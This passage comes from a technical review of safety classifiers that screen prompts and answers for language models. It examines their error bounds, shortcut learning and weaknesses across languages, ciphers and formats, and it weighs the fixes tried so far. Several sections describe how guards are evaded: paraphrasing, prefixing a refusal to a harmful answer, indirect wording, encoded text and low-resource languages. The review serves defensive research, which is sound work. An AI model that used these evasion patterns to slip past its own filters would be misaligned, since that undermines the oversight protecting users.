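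The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, English plus Swahili, that any single classifier in the family can reach. Suppose the family consists of all rules a developer could apply to the vectors of one base model. If those vectors capture little of what Swahili text means, even the best rule will make many mistakes on it, and λ will be large. A large λ therefore suggests poor comprehension of Swahili. If the divergence is large but λ is small, one rule can classify both languages well, but training on English examples alone may not find it.

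Suppose a guard mislabels 5% of English prompts, half the divergence is 0.40, and the best joint classifier mislabels 2% of English prompts and 3% of Swahili ones, so λ is 0.05. The bound is then

0.05 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.50.

The guard is guaranteed to mislabel at most half of the Swahili prompts. Random guessing would also mislabel half of a balanced test set on average, so this guarantee is not useful.

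The guard's true error in Swahili could still be 5%, because the bound has to hold for every classifier in the family, including the worst. The 0.40 comes from the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two languages, and the trained guard may resemble neither. If the family includes one classifier that flags all text in Arabic script and another that flags nothing, the two never disagree in English and always disagree in Arabic. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows any error. Ciphers are almost as easy to tell from plain text as Arabic is from English, yet He and colleagues' probes worked nearly perfectly on ciphered text once the model had learned to read it.

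The divergence also depends on how the model represents the text. Ben-David and colleagues called a good representation crucial in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. If a model places English and Swahili sentences with the same meaning close together, simple rules will treat them alike and the divergence will be small. But a representation can also discard too much information. If a model gave every sentence the same vector, the divergence would be zero, but no rule could separate harmful from harmless sentences in either language, so with balanced classes λ would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

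Even with a tight bound on its total error, a classifier could miss every harmful prompt if such prompts are rare. If one Swahili prompt in 100 is harmful, a classifier that labels every prompt safe has an error rate of only 1%.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* describes an attempt to get a stricter guarantee by proving that a classifier flags every vector in a region around known harmful ones. The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and drew boxes around the internal vectors of 10,000 toxic examples. Because each classifier ends in a weighted sum, the lowest score in a box lies at a corner, which a program can find directly. For all three classifiers, every configuration of boxes had at least one corner that scored as safe.

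Here too, a guarantee is missing, but no failure has been demonstrated. Suppose a classifier scores each text as x + 2y + 4 and calls anything above 0 toxic. Four toxic texts at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) score 7, 1, 6 and 2, so the classifier catches them all. But the smallest box around them includes the corner (−3, −1), which scores −1 and would be classed as non-toxic. Perhaps no text produces that vector. The researchers couldn't check this for their own corners because they couldn't turn them back into text.

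### When harmful and harmless inputs have the same representation

Some failures are certain. Suppose a guard blocks every prompt whose vector falls in some region B. Let P(B) be the share of harmful prompts in that region and Q(B) the share of harmless ones. If half of all prompts are harmful, the guard's accuracy is

½ P(B) + ½ (1 − Q(B)) = ½ (1 + P(B) − Q(B)).

The largest possible value of P(B) − Q(B), over all regions, is the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless vectors. The best accuracy that any rule can reach is therefore

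½ (1 + TV).

For example, suppose a poor representation can produce only three different vectors. Of the harmful prompts, 60% get the first vector, 30% the second and 10% the third. For harmless prompts, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The best rule blocks every prompt that gets the first vector. It catches 60% of the harmful prompts and passes 90% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 75%. TV is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the formula also gives 75%.

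If the two groups have identical vectors, TV is zero and no rule can be more than 50% accurate. More labelled examples can't help, because a rule has to give the same verdict to the same vector. The ciphers that the guards' base models couldn't decode probably come close to this case, although the probes could still use differences in length.

The limit applies only to a fixed representation. Two different prompts almost always become different tokens, so the input usually contains the information needed to tell them apart, but the network fails to extract it. Training the network itself can raise the limit, but fitting a new rule to its existing vectors can't.

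A misplaced threshold can produce the same 50% accuracy, but a few dozen labelled prompts can be enough to correct it. If harmful prompts score between 0.2 and 0.4 and harmless ones below 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 blocks nothing, while one of 0.15 separates them perfectly. If both groups are spread the same way between 0.1 and 0.4, labelled prompts would show only that no threshold works. The lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages seem to fall between these two cases, since a few local examples recovered many but not all of the missing refusals.

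### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit that comes from computing power instead of training data. They assume a powerful model that answers some prompts harmfully, and a filter that runs much faster than the model. Developers may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals when it is in use. The filter must also let through a varied stream of innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. The last assumption, from cryptography, is that a message can be locked so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, with no faster way to open it.

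Under these assumptions, for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model by pointing out that an equally powerful filter could replace the model, and someone would then have to align the filter. They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, including filters stronger than the model, but there they assume that it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

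The theorem shows that such models exist, not that any current model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost over $60 million. That is a fair reason for caution, but the existence of some models that defeat filters does not establish their broader conclusion that no external filter can make an AI system safe.

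The theorem has little direct bearing on ordinary languages and common encodings. Most guards were trained on too little Swahili, but nothing suggests that understanding it takes more computation than a small guard can perform. Encoded text also tends to look odd, whereas the harmful prompts in the theorem look just like innocent ones. Wei and colleagues' warning against putting a weak filter in front of a strong model still applies.

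### Shortcuts within English

The bound allows a guard to do well on training-like tests by relying on shortcuts, which are features that accompany a label in the training data but don't determine it. English inputs are useful for finding shortcuts because poor comprehension of the language can't explain the errors.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched guards' training data for words that go with one label. They ranked each word w for each label y by local mutual information,

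LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)),

which is high when a word is both common and strongly tied to the label. Suppose half of all examples are safe, and 30% contain a question mark, nine tenths of them safe. The question mark then scores 0.27 × ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.16. A word that occurs in only 1% of examples, all of them safe, scores 0.007.

In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts were often questions, and harmful ones were often commands. Tasawong and colleagues added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones without changing what each prompt requested. One guard then missed 20 of them, up from about 5, and another missed 135, up from about 40. The earlier counts are estimated from the guards' recall on the same test set. Keywords therefore influenced the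 verdicts, but both guards still caught most of the harmful prompts.

The researchers also tried to subtract the keywords' influence. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a fraction of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for harm-related words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but cut its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-sounding words lowered precision and raised recall, by smaller amounts. WildGuard had been classifying some prompts correctly because of their keywords, and subtracting the keywords' influence didn't make it better at recognizing harm.

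A guard can also learn a shortcut based on a whole idea, such as refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets for training guards that judge answers. In one, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "harmless". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". Developers often get harmless answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models that don't, which explains the pattern. But an answer can contain a refusal and still give harmful information.

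Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal at the start of 282 harmful answers. They used three versions of the refusal and counted an answer as flipped if any version changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals.

| Guards, by training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three guards trained on the two datasets | 16.0–37.7% | 0.7–5.7% |
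| Two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers | 4.9–5.6% | 3.6–5.3% |

Four guards with undisclosed training data had flip rates between 6.0% and 18.1%. The most affected guard had a flip rate of 37.7%. It had caught only 67.4% of the unaltered answers, so the flips made up more than half of the harmful answers it had detected.

Only the inserted sentence changed, so the refusals caused the verdicts to flip. The link to training data is less certain because the guards also differ in other ways. Isolated keywords can't explain the result for the most affected guard, because complete refusals flipped far more verdicts than fragments of them, and a fragment with no refusal in it flipped none. That guard apparently detects the meaning of a refusal but treats it as evidence that the rest of the text is harmless.

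*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers an explanation for similar shortcuts in refusal training. A model can fit its training data early by relying on simple cues such as alarming words. The remaining error is then too small to drive much further learning, so the model never fully learns to recognise harmful intent. This would explain why shortcuts persist even with large training sets, as long as the cues keep predicting the labels.

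Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether four guards confuse harm with blunt wording. The study used 647 harmful English requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Two AI judges and two human annotators checked the rewrites. With thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, the guards flagged 15% to 59% of the indirect versions and 76% to 99% of the blunt ones.

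Karne then computed the average shift in Qwen3Guard's internal vectors when requests were worded bluntly instead of indirectly. Adding this shift to the vectors for indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A shift computed the same way from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random shift had no effect. This is causal evidence that bluntness drives the verdict, though in only one guard.

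Training on more examples can replace one shortcut with another. After Karne fine-tuned the guard on all three versions of the harmful requests, the guard caught 98% of the unseen indirect requests that the protected model would answer, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because that wording had appeared only in harmful training examples. Adding harmless requests in all three styles reduced these false alarms to 1.1% and still left detection at 89%. Similarly, a developer who adds only harmful Swahili examples to an English dataset may train the guard to treat Swahili itself as a sign of harm.

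### Evidence that a guard recognises harm

A classifier that recognises harm should give the same verdict when only the form of an input changes, and a different verdict when a small edit makes a harmful input harmless or the reverse. Both tests are needed, because a classifier that allows every input would pass the first, and one that only detects a particular word could pass the second if the edit removed that word.

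Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested the first requirement on six guards. They had a language model paraphrase answers and then remove any paraphrases that had changed the meaning. Fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently judged safe had a paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe. Rewording therefore mostly let harmful answers through. These rates count an answer if even one paraphrase reversed the verdict, so they rise with the number of paraphrases, and some paraphrases may have softened the content.

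Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to score all versions of an answer similarly. Training towards the average score made verdicts very stable, but accuracy on a separate test fell because the guards drifted towards classifying everything as safe. A more cautious target reduced reversals and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The gains only partly extended to styles left out of the training, such as legal jargon. In two of the guards, reversals became rarer for answers they had confidently classified as unsafe but more common for those they had confidently classified as safe.

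Meeting the second requirement takes matched pairs of harmful and harmless texts. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites research from 2020 in which small edits to a text reversed its correct label, and classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the edited ones. HaloGuard's developers wrote such pairs for every subcategory of harm they cover and gave the harmless versions a realistic purpose, such as journalism or teaching. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) describes 4,875 medical pairs matched by topic, style and length. In its largest set, the violating prompts average 123.5 characters and the acceptable ones 123.8, so a classifier can't use length to tell them apart, as it could in the cipher experiments.

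A strict score for such pairs counts only those in which both verdicts are right. A guard that reacts to the topic alone gives both prompts the same verdict and scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. To test whether a guard has learned a concept that holds across languages and formats, researchers could translate, encode or record both prompts in each pair and check whether the guard still separates them. They would first have to confirm that the guard's base model understands the new form. Balani and Panda ran a similar test in nine languages, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but they measured a probe on a general model rather than a guard's verdicts.

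### Harm that a filter scores as safe

A filter that can only block inputs does nothing to those it scores as safe. They reach the model exactly as they would have without the filter, and the only remaining protection is the model's own refusal. The chance that a harmful request gets an answer is then

P(answered) = P(filter passes it) × P(model answers it, given that the filter passes it).

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and the model would answer 10% of harmful requests without the filter. Together they reduce the share answered to 1% only if their failures are independent. If the filter misses exactly the requests that the model would answer, the model still answers 10%, the same share as without the filter.

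Karne found that the guards' failures overlap with those of the models they protect. The main protected model, Gemma 4 31B, answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly, which is also where the guards were weakest. A request counted as answered if the model complied in any of eight attempts, so these numbers are higher than they would be with a single attempt. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and two AI graders judged at least one of the answers harmful in 86% of these cases. The four guards each let through between 153 and 321 of the 344.

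Karne combined the four guards with three monitors that read the protected model's internal vectors, keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1%. Together, the seven filters let through 184 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 that the best guard let through alone. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two filters missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

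## Training classifiers on more languages and formats

If a classifier misses harmful text in a language because its training data left that language out, developers can try adding examples in that language. Most languages have few labelled examples of harmful text, so developers translate English data and hope that training on some languages also improves detection in others. The size of that improvement is evidence about whether classifiers learn a general concept of harm.

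### Seventeen languages

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety classifier trained on 1.91 million pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. These include Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Thai, but no low-resource languages. About 1.47 million pairs are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. The rest come from two collections of real conversations with chatbots.

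Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English pairs, and a larger Llama model resolved their disagreements using the dataset's existing labels. The translations kept the labels of their English originals. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly in other languages. For the 29,000 test pairs, GPT-4o translated WildGuardMix's test portion, critiqued its draft translations and revised them.

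Human annotators checked 50 texts in each of the 16 languages other than English. The translations mostly kept their labels. The annotators' majority verdict on a translation almost always matched their verdict on the English original, with an average agreement of 0.94 (1 is perfect), though it probably helped that the same people judged both versions. The labels themselves were debatable, because annotators agreed much less with each other about what was harmful, with scores between 0.33 and 0.48 depending on the language.

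Translating a dataset also copies its flaws. Feng and colleagues found that WildGuardMix labels every refusal of a harmful prompt as harmless. Unless the relabelling corrected this, classifiers can learn the same shortcut from the data in all 17 languages.

On its own test set, the 7B version of PolyGuard scored an F1 of 87.1 on prompts and 74.1 on answers, compared with 68.0 and 65.7 for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard had an advantage there because its training and test data come from the same dataset. Other test sets are fairer, but for those Kumar and colleagues published only an English score and one average for all other languages. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for XSafety and MultiJail.

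| F1, English / other languages | OpenAI's moderation test set | XSafety | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.4 / 69.5 | 72.1 / 35.3 | 93.9 / 86.4 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 69.3 / 63.0 | 70.3 / 33.2 | 94.4 / 73.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.7 / 74.0 | 60.8 / 25.7 | 79.9 / 78.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive 7B (English only) | 71.1 / 59.2 | 66.6 / 35.5 | 90.9 / 79.5 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 70.9 / 49.4 | 61.2 / 26.0 | 89.2 / 41.8 |

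The two PolyGuard models are the most useful comparison because they share their training data and both build on Qwen2.5. On MultiJail, the larger model loses 7.5 points outside English and the smaller one loses 21. The difference must therefore come from the size of the base model, presumably because the larger one handles these languages better.

Aegis-Defensive, an English-only guard, scores 79.5 on MultiJail in other languages, so English training evidently carries over to some extent. On OpenAI's set, it scores 12 points lower outside English, while PolyGuard 7B and Llama Guard 3 score about 5 points lower. Multilingual training may explain that difference, but the guards also have different base models, and nobody trained an English-only PolyGuard for comparison. On XSafety, PolyGuard's drop is as large as Llama Guard 3's.

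The results are similar for prompts that combine several languages. In one test, mixing languages lowered PolyGuard 7B's score from 94.1 to 88.6 and the score of MD-Judge, an earlier guard, from 91.2 to 50.0.

The kind of training text also matters. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of the 7B guard on only the translations and another on only the real conversations. Both datasets were multilingual, but the first version averaged 85.0 on PolyGuard's test set and the second 64.7. The two versions scored about the same (74.6) on the other multilingual test sets, so having less data can't fully explain the 20-point gap. Sexual content is the most common harm in the conversations, whereas nonviolent crime and hate are the most common in WildGuardMix, so a guard can be trained on examples in a language and still lack examples of the harms it needs to detect in that language.

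### Thirteen languages for a hundred

*CREST* goes further and tries to cover 100 languages with training data in 13. The guard is built on XLM-R, an encoder that learned from ordinary text in all 100. Its developers chose the 13 languages and trained the guard as follows:

1. They translated MultiJail's harmful prompts into all 100 languages.
2. They ran every translation through XLM-R and averaged the vectors of its tokens, which gave one vector per sentence.
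3. They averaged the sentence vectors in each language to get one vector per language.
4. They sorted these 100 vectors into eight clusters with k-means, a method that groups points around shared centres.
5. They picked between one and three languages with plenty of data from each cluster.
6. They translated Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with 30,000 training examples, into the chosen languages.
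7. They added a layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and trained the whole network on the combined data.

The larger version has about half a billion parameters. Its 13 languages are English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The clusters only partly follow language families. Tamil is in the same cluster as Hindi, although the two are unrelated, and Esperanto is grouped with Indonesian.

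The developers then tested the guard on six safety test sets translated into 11 languages that were missing from its safety training. Its average F1 was 86.3 in English and ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. In French, Italian and Portuguese, which were also missing, the guard scored between 85.3 and 86.1. PolyGuard 0.5B, which had training data in those three languages, scored between 85.3 and 86.6.

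The developers report that languages in Latin script scored well more consistently, and they attribute Icelandic's low score to its complex word forms, which the tokenizer splits into many pieces. But script doesn't explain much here, since Georgian, which has its own alphabet, scored 85.0, ahead of Hausa and Afrikaans, which use Latin letters.

### More harm caught or more prompts flagged

These averages make the transfer look almost free, but four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts. A guard can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is always 1 and

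F1 = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is recall. A guard that flagged everything would score 100. The other two sets, Aegis 2.0's test portion and JailbreakBench, include harmless prompts. In JailbreakBench, half of the prompts are harmless and cover the same topics as the harmful ones, so flagging everything would score 66.7.

The table separates the two kinds of test set. The averages are calculated from the published scores of the larger guard.

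| F1 | Four harmful-only sets | Aegis 2.0 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Average of 11 unseen languages | 88.4 | 81.3 | 73.7 |
| Hausa | 88.4 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Thai | 90.0 | 79.8 | 68.6 |

On harmful prompts alone, the guard does as well in languages it wasn't trained on as in English. When harmless prompts are included, it scores about four points lower in those languages, most likely because it flags more of the harmless prompts. In Thai, it catches more harmful prompts than in English, but on JailbreakBench it scores barely higher than a program that flags every prompt.

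F1 on a balanced set is 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is the share of harmful prompts caught and f is the false-positive rate, so f can be estimated by assuming a value for r. If the guard caught 90% of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts in both languages, it would wrongly flag about 41% of the harmless ones in English and 72% in Thai. *CREST* gives no false-positive rates, so the true figures could differ. If the only problem is that the guard scores all Thai prompts too high, a separate threshold for Thai might help, much as a few local examples helped Aziz and colleagues recalibrate refusal.

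The same problem affects the study's test of the clusters. The developers trained one guard on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, then tested each on six languages from the Hindi cluster and six from the Chinese cluster.

| Average F1 by training language | Chinese | Hindi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi's cluster, harmful-only sets | 86.2 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Hindi's cluster, sets with harmless prompts | 75.7 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
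| Chinese's cluster, harmful-only sets | 89.2 | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Chinese's cluster, sets with harmless prompts | 79.2 | 78.3 | 77.0 |

The developers conclude that transfer works better within a cluster, and that combining the two languages helps both clusters. The results support the first conclusion, but on the sets with harmless prompts the advantage is only about one point, so nearly all of the protection transfers between clusters. The second conclusion is doubtful because training on both languages raised scores on the harmful-only sets and lowered them on the sets with harmless prompts, which is what happens when a guard flags more of everything.

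Training directly on a low-resource language added little. In Assamese, a guard trained on Assamese averaged 84.7 and one trained on Hindi averaged 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one, 86.1 to 85.6. But across the 15 languages of the cluster, the Sindhi-trained guard averaged only 78.0, compared with 85.6 for the Hindi-trained one, so the choice of training language matters a good deal when a guard trained on one language has to cover many. These averages include the harmful-only sets.

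### What translated data leave out

Machine translation supplied both the training data and the tests for these languages, so the scores don't measure how the guard handles text that people write in Hausa or Sindhi. One of *CREST*'s tests, Cultural Kaleidoscope, gives some idea of the difference. Its questions are tied to particular cultures and all count as harmful, so the larger guard's score of 56.8 corresponds to a recall of about 40%. PolyGuard 7B scored 75.7, a recall of about 61%. The smaller version of CREST beat the larger one by almost 13 points, so adding parameters doesn't reliably help with harms that the training data leave out. PolyGuard also did poorly on the local rules in Abdullahi and colleagues' test.

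The translations contain many errors, especially in longer texts. GPT-4o judged 87% of the French prompts from one of PolyGuard's two translation models to be entirely correct, but only 28% of the French answers. Most of the other answers had minor errors, and 5% were bad. Removing poor translations from the training data made the Qwen-based guard worse on most test sets but improved another guard built on Ministral. Kumar and colleagues suggest that noisy training text may resemble the noisy text in the tests.

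Translation errors do more damage when a guard has to translate each input before judging it. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) put most of their multilingual training into a translator. They extended an open translation model from about 50 languages to 132, using text that included harmful content because they suspected the original model had seen too little of it. A second model, with three billion parameters, judges the English translation and writes out its reasons. Five AI judges labeled its training data, and a text counted as unsafe if at least two of them classified it that way.

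The test used 500 texts in English and their translations into the other languages.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Harmful texts missed | 4% | 35% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 1% | 23% |

Both columns come from the same judging model and the same texts, so the loss must come from translation, including whatever was already lost when the test texts were machine-translated. False positives and false negatives both rose, so a different threshold wouldn't fix the errors. Some of the worst results were in high-resource languages. X-Guard scored 70% in French and 71% in Spanish, where Llama Guard 3 scored 87% and 81%, but it beat Llama Guard 3 in Hindi, 85% to 73%. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures and suspect that making one small translator cover so many languages made it worse at each.

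### Refusal training that starts from English

Refusal can also spread from one language to others. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for refusal. They measured how much each unit in the model's layers contributed to refusing harmful requests and to answering ordinary ones, and kept the units that mattered mainly for refusal. They then linked units in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. They computed one such network, which they call a safety pathway, for each language.

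To test whether the pathways affect refusal, the researchers replaced the activity of the pathways' units with their average activity on harmless text. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the unsafe-response rate outside English from 33% to 83% on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Doing the same to a random pathway of equal size changed almost nothing. Disabling only the part that a language shares with English raised the rate to 92%. This is causal evidence that Qwen3 uses some of the same units to refuse in English and in other languages, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a refusal direction from one language works in many others.

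The researchers then trained only the parameters in the English pathway, which make up less than 1% of the model. They trained one version on English requests and refusals alone, and the other on the same data plus translations.

| Average unsafe-response rate (%) | Before | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
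| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Training on English alone produced most of the improvement in Gemma. Qwen3's results are harder to interpret. Its rate on MultiJail seems to rise after English-only training, but elsewhere Miao and colleagues give its starting rate as 28.1%, which would mean the rate fell. The averages may cover different languages, or someone may have swapped two columns. Either way, adding translations helped Qwen3 much more than English alone did.

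Another test left one language at a time out of Gemma's training. On MultiJail, the average unsafe-response rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

The choice of pathway may matter less than the researchers claim. Training random pathways of the same size on the same data cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 9.0%, while training the safety pathways cut it to 5.0%, so most of Llama's gain came from the data. In Qwen3, the choice of pathway did matter, because training random pathways barely helped (26.9%, compared with 8.3% for the safety pathways).

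Models can also reach low unsafe-response rates by refusing too much. On XSTest, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones, refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. However, XSTest is in English, and the risk of over-refusal is in the other languages. The translated training data consisted of harmful requests and refusals, so a model could learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm, as could a guard trained only on harmful Swahili examples. The models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary exam questions in several languages, which rules out blanket refusal, but nobody tested them on harmless Swahili requests that sound dangerous.

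### What transfer says about concepts

The 11 languages in *CREST*'s test were absent from its safety training, but XLM-R had already been trained on ordinary text in all of them, so it can probably process text in them. The guard does not miss much more harm in Hausa than in English, which is evidence against a strict form of the coverage hypothesis, in which each language needs its own examples. The leave-one-out results for Gemma are also evidence against this strict form.

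Shortcuts can transfer across languages, just as concepts can. XLM-R places words with similar meanings from different languages close together, which shrinks the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A guard that learned to react to "bomb" in English will then also react to the Hausa word, whether or not it can recognize dangerous requests. Good recall in a new language shows that the guard learned something that doesn't depend on English words, but it could have learned the topic rather than the danger.

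JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless prompts cover the same topics, so a classifier cannot separate them by topic alone. On this benchmark, the larger guard beats flagging everything by 11 points in English and by 7 in the unseen languages. The small margin in English suggests that much of what the guard learned is about topic. Its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones on the same subject also seems to transfer less well to new languages than topic recognition does. If so, translating more harmful prompts into more languages will mostly add false alarms, and developers would gain more by adding harmless prompts about dangerous subjects in each language.

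## Converting inputs, reading internal states and blocking unreadable text

Even a guard trained on a hundred languages will receive kinds of input that its training left out. Operators have four other remedies that don't require examples of every kind: converting the input to plain English before the guard classifies it, classifying the protected model's internal vectors, blocking text that looks encoded, and checking the model's answer.

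### Converting the input to plain English

A converter takes foreign-language text, encoded text, a picture of text or a recording, and outputs plain English for the guard. The operator needs no new safety examples, but the harm has to survive the conversion and the guard then has to catch it. If 90% of harmful inputs convert faithfully and the guard catches 95% of those, this route catches

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855,

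or 85.5% of the harm. A spoken request in Swahili needs both transcription and translation. If each step is faithful 90% of the time, the share falls to 77%. The guard may also catch some badly converted inputs, so the true figure can be a little higher.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a converter in front of Llama Guard 3 8B and fine-tunes the guard on disguised harmful prompts. The converter decodes one common text encoding, undoes one simple cipher and translates Zulu. The researchers tested each part on 1,879 harmful prompts disguised in ten ways, but the converter addresses only three of the ten disguises. Most of the others wrap the request in role-play or program code.

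| | Disguised harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% |
| With conversion | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% |
| With both | 94.1% |

Conversion raised detection by an average of 18.6 points across all ten disguises. If it affected only the three it was built for, detection on those three would have risen by about 62 points, from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard 3 catches 82% of the same prompts in plain English, so conversion would have recovered most of what it could, and the operator would need a better guard to go much further.

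Fine-tuning gained more overall than conversion, and adding conversion to the fine-tuned guard gained less than two further points. But the fine-tuning examples used the same ten disguises as the test and were all labelled unsafe, so the guard could have learned to flag any text that looks encoded. The harmless test prompts were 2,000 ordinary English instructions, so the test couldn't show whether the guard wrongly flags harmless encoded text. A converter at least lets the guard judge the decoded content.

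The converter helps only with forms that its developers expected. In the published procedure, any text in neither the known encoding nor Zulu goes to the cipher step, which tries each possible key until a language detector classifies the result as English. An ordinary French prompt would go through the same search. If the detector misclassified one of the results as English, the guard would classify nonsense instead of the prompt. Yang and colleagues didn't test ordinary prompts in other languages.

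Across all prompts, conversion added a median of about 38 milliseconds to the guard's 333, almost all of it for the cipher search. Only about one in twelve prompts was in Zulu, so this median doesn't measure how long a user waits for a translation.

Poor translation can make a translation-based guard much less accurate. The guard that Upadhayay and Behzadan built was 97.2% accurate in English but 70.4% accurate across 132 languages. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its wording with a reference translation. After fine-tuning, their translator averaged 39.7 in the languages it originally supported and 19.1 in the ones they added.

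The same system did better on prompts that mix several languages, which it translates piece by piece. On 100 such prompts, half of them harmful, it classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few prompts, but translating piece by piece is a sensible way to handle text that a single-language translator would garble.

### Translation against direct classification

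The alternative to translating is to run a multilingual classifier on the original text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared the two approaches in 17 languages. It tested toxicity classifiers, which are much smaller than most current guards and look for abuse instead of dangerous requests. People wrote all the test texts in the original languages and labelled them by hand, which is an advantage over most tests of guards.

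Translation gave a higher AUROC than direct classification in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier was trained on a different kind of data from the test data, but in only 3 of 7 when both were the same kind. A developer with good training data in the local language may therefore do better without translation, but few low-resource languages have such data.

The count of 13 probably overstates translation's advantage somewhat. For each language, the researchers compared the best translation-based system with the best direct classifier, and chose both after seeing the test results. They had more translation-based systems to choose from, because they could pair any of four translators with any classifier that handled English. When they used one fixed multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, though they could again choose the best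 translator.

Translation helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good translators, which limits its value for the languages where guards are weakest. But Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model that the researchers also used as a judge, classified English translations more accurately than the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. This is probably because the model processed these languages so poorly that even an imperfect translation helped.

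A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate toxic text. If it returns an apology in English instead, the classifier labels the apology harmless. The most offensive messages are then the most likely to get through. Li and colleagues had the same problem with their translator.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation data reduced refusals to translate in every language. Human annotators checked a small sample of texts that the original model had refused and found that the fine-tuned model translated all of them. Fine-tuning also improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with more web text, but reduced accuracy in some low-resource ones. An operator could treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign and send the original text for further checks.

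Extracting text from images and transcribing speech can give a text guard the words in a picture or recording, but not the sound of a child's voice or a threat that arises from a picture and its caption together.

### Classifying the protected model's vectors

The protected model already processes every prompt, so a classifier can use the internal vectors the model produces. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for a layer where sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors in different languages. What a classifier learns about detecting harm from that layer in one language should apply in others.

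To find the layer, the researchers compared English sentences with their translations. For each layer they calculated

U = average cos(e_i, l_i) − average cos(e_i, l_j), for i ≠ j,

where e_i is the vector of an English sentence, l_i is the vector of its translation and l_j is the vector of a different sentence's translation. Here cos is the cosine similarity.

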